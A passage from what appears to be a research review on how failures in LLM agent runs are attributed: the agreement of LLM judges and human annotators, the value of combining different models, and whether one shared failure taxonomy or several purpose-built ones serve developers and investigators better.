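High agreement can be misleading too. Two closely related judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs. Both also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, although their instructions defined a mistake as something that leads to a wrong outcome. Across all four main judges, 66 per cent of the marked steps showed no fall in the agent's chance of success, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the step where it fell most.

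Using a human annotator didn't solve this problem either. The annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, gave the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs. They reported far fewer false mistakes in successful runs than the GPT-6 judges did, but many of the steps they marked also showed no loss. The study had only one human annotator, so it couldn't measure how much human annotators differ from one another.

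Asking the same model again is a weak check because its repeated answers understate the uncertainty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, answers varied more between models than between repeated runs of one model. Combining three different models also matched the experts' ranking of faulty steps better than asking one model three times. On hand-built agent systems, the combinations scored 0.48 to 0.50 and the single models 0.37 to 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer can therefore use judges from different companies and personally read the runs on which they disagree, as in *ReCast*.

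### One shared taxonomy or several?

The best argument for a shared taxonomy is that it would make rare failures easier to study. If twenty companies each see a particular failure once a year and each files it under a different heading, none of them is likely to notice a pattern. With a common label, someone could find the cases and study them together. Shared labels would also let a buyer compare two suppliers' failure reports and spare researchers from working out whether two "planning errors" are the same thing.

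A shared taxonomy seems possible at a coarse level. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) merged the findings of 27 papers into six clusters: tool calls, planning, decline over long tasks, coordination, security and safety, and measurement problems. However, the last cluster covers faults in the tests rather than in the agents, and engineers can't tell what to repair from a label as broad as "planning".

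Taxonomies can also use the same name for different things. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopts MAST's three groups but includes faults in outside interfaces under system design, and a single model's hallucinations under misalignment between agents. MAST has no failure mode for either. Combining MAESTRO's counts with MAST's would therefore give a total with no clear definition.

Supporters of having several taxonomies can argue that a label is useful only if it helps someone decide what to do. After the €90 refund, a security tester would want to know whether a customer could cause the same mistake deliberately, and through which message or document. A developer needs to know which step failed and how it might be fixed. A manager planning next year's work needs to know how often such refunds happen, what they cost and which team owns the fix. One label can't convey all of this,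 and a taxonomy detailed enough to cover it would be slow to apply and hard to agree on.

Purpose-built taxonomies can lead directly to repairs. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed tasks to find ways to change the software around an agent without changing the agent itself. They matched five of their six failure modes to a type of change. For example, if agents made mistakes comparing or ranking tool results, the tool could do the comparison. On tasks kept out of the analysis, the changes improved success rates by 6.7 to 12.5 per cent on average. They did not test whether engineers using another taxonomy would have found the same repairs.

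A narrow taxonomy can also include failures too specific for a general one. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a label for agents that rely on the previews in search results without opening the pages. GPT-5-mini failed this way on 20 of 100 difficult search tasks. The label suggests an obvious change to a search agent but would be useless for an agent that issues refunds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accordingly advises developers to derive their first taxonomy from their own system's trajectories.

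The case for using several taxonomies is stronger in testing and repair than in learning from rare incidents, where shared labels are more useful. Companies could meet both needs by sharing a basic record of each failure and keeping their own labels. The record would describe what happened, where the fault entered, where someone noticed it, what evidence was available, what harm followed, and which rule investigators used to identify the decisive step. Other investigators could then apply their own taxonomy to the same facts. MAESTRO already exports runs from different agent frameworks in a common format, which would help technically. Customers' private data would still limit what companies could share.

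There is little direct evidence on whether any of these labels lead to better repairs. Li and colleagues leave open whether theirs work better than sorting failures by visible symptoms. Researchers could test the labels by giving comparable engineering teams the same failures with different labels, or none, and measuring how quickly each team finds a repair that also works on new cases.
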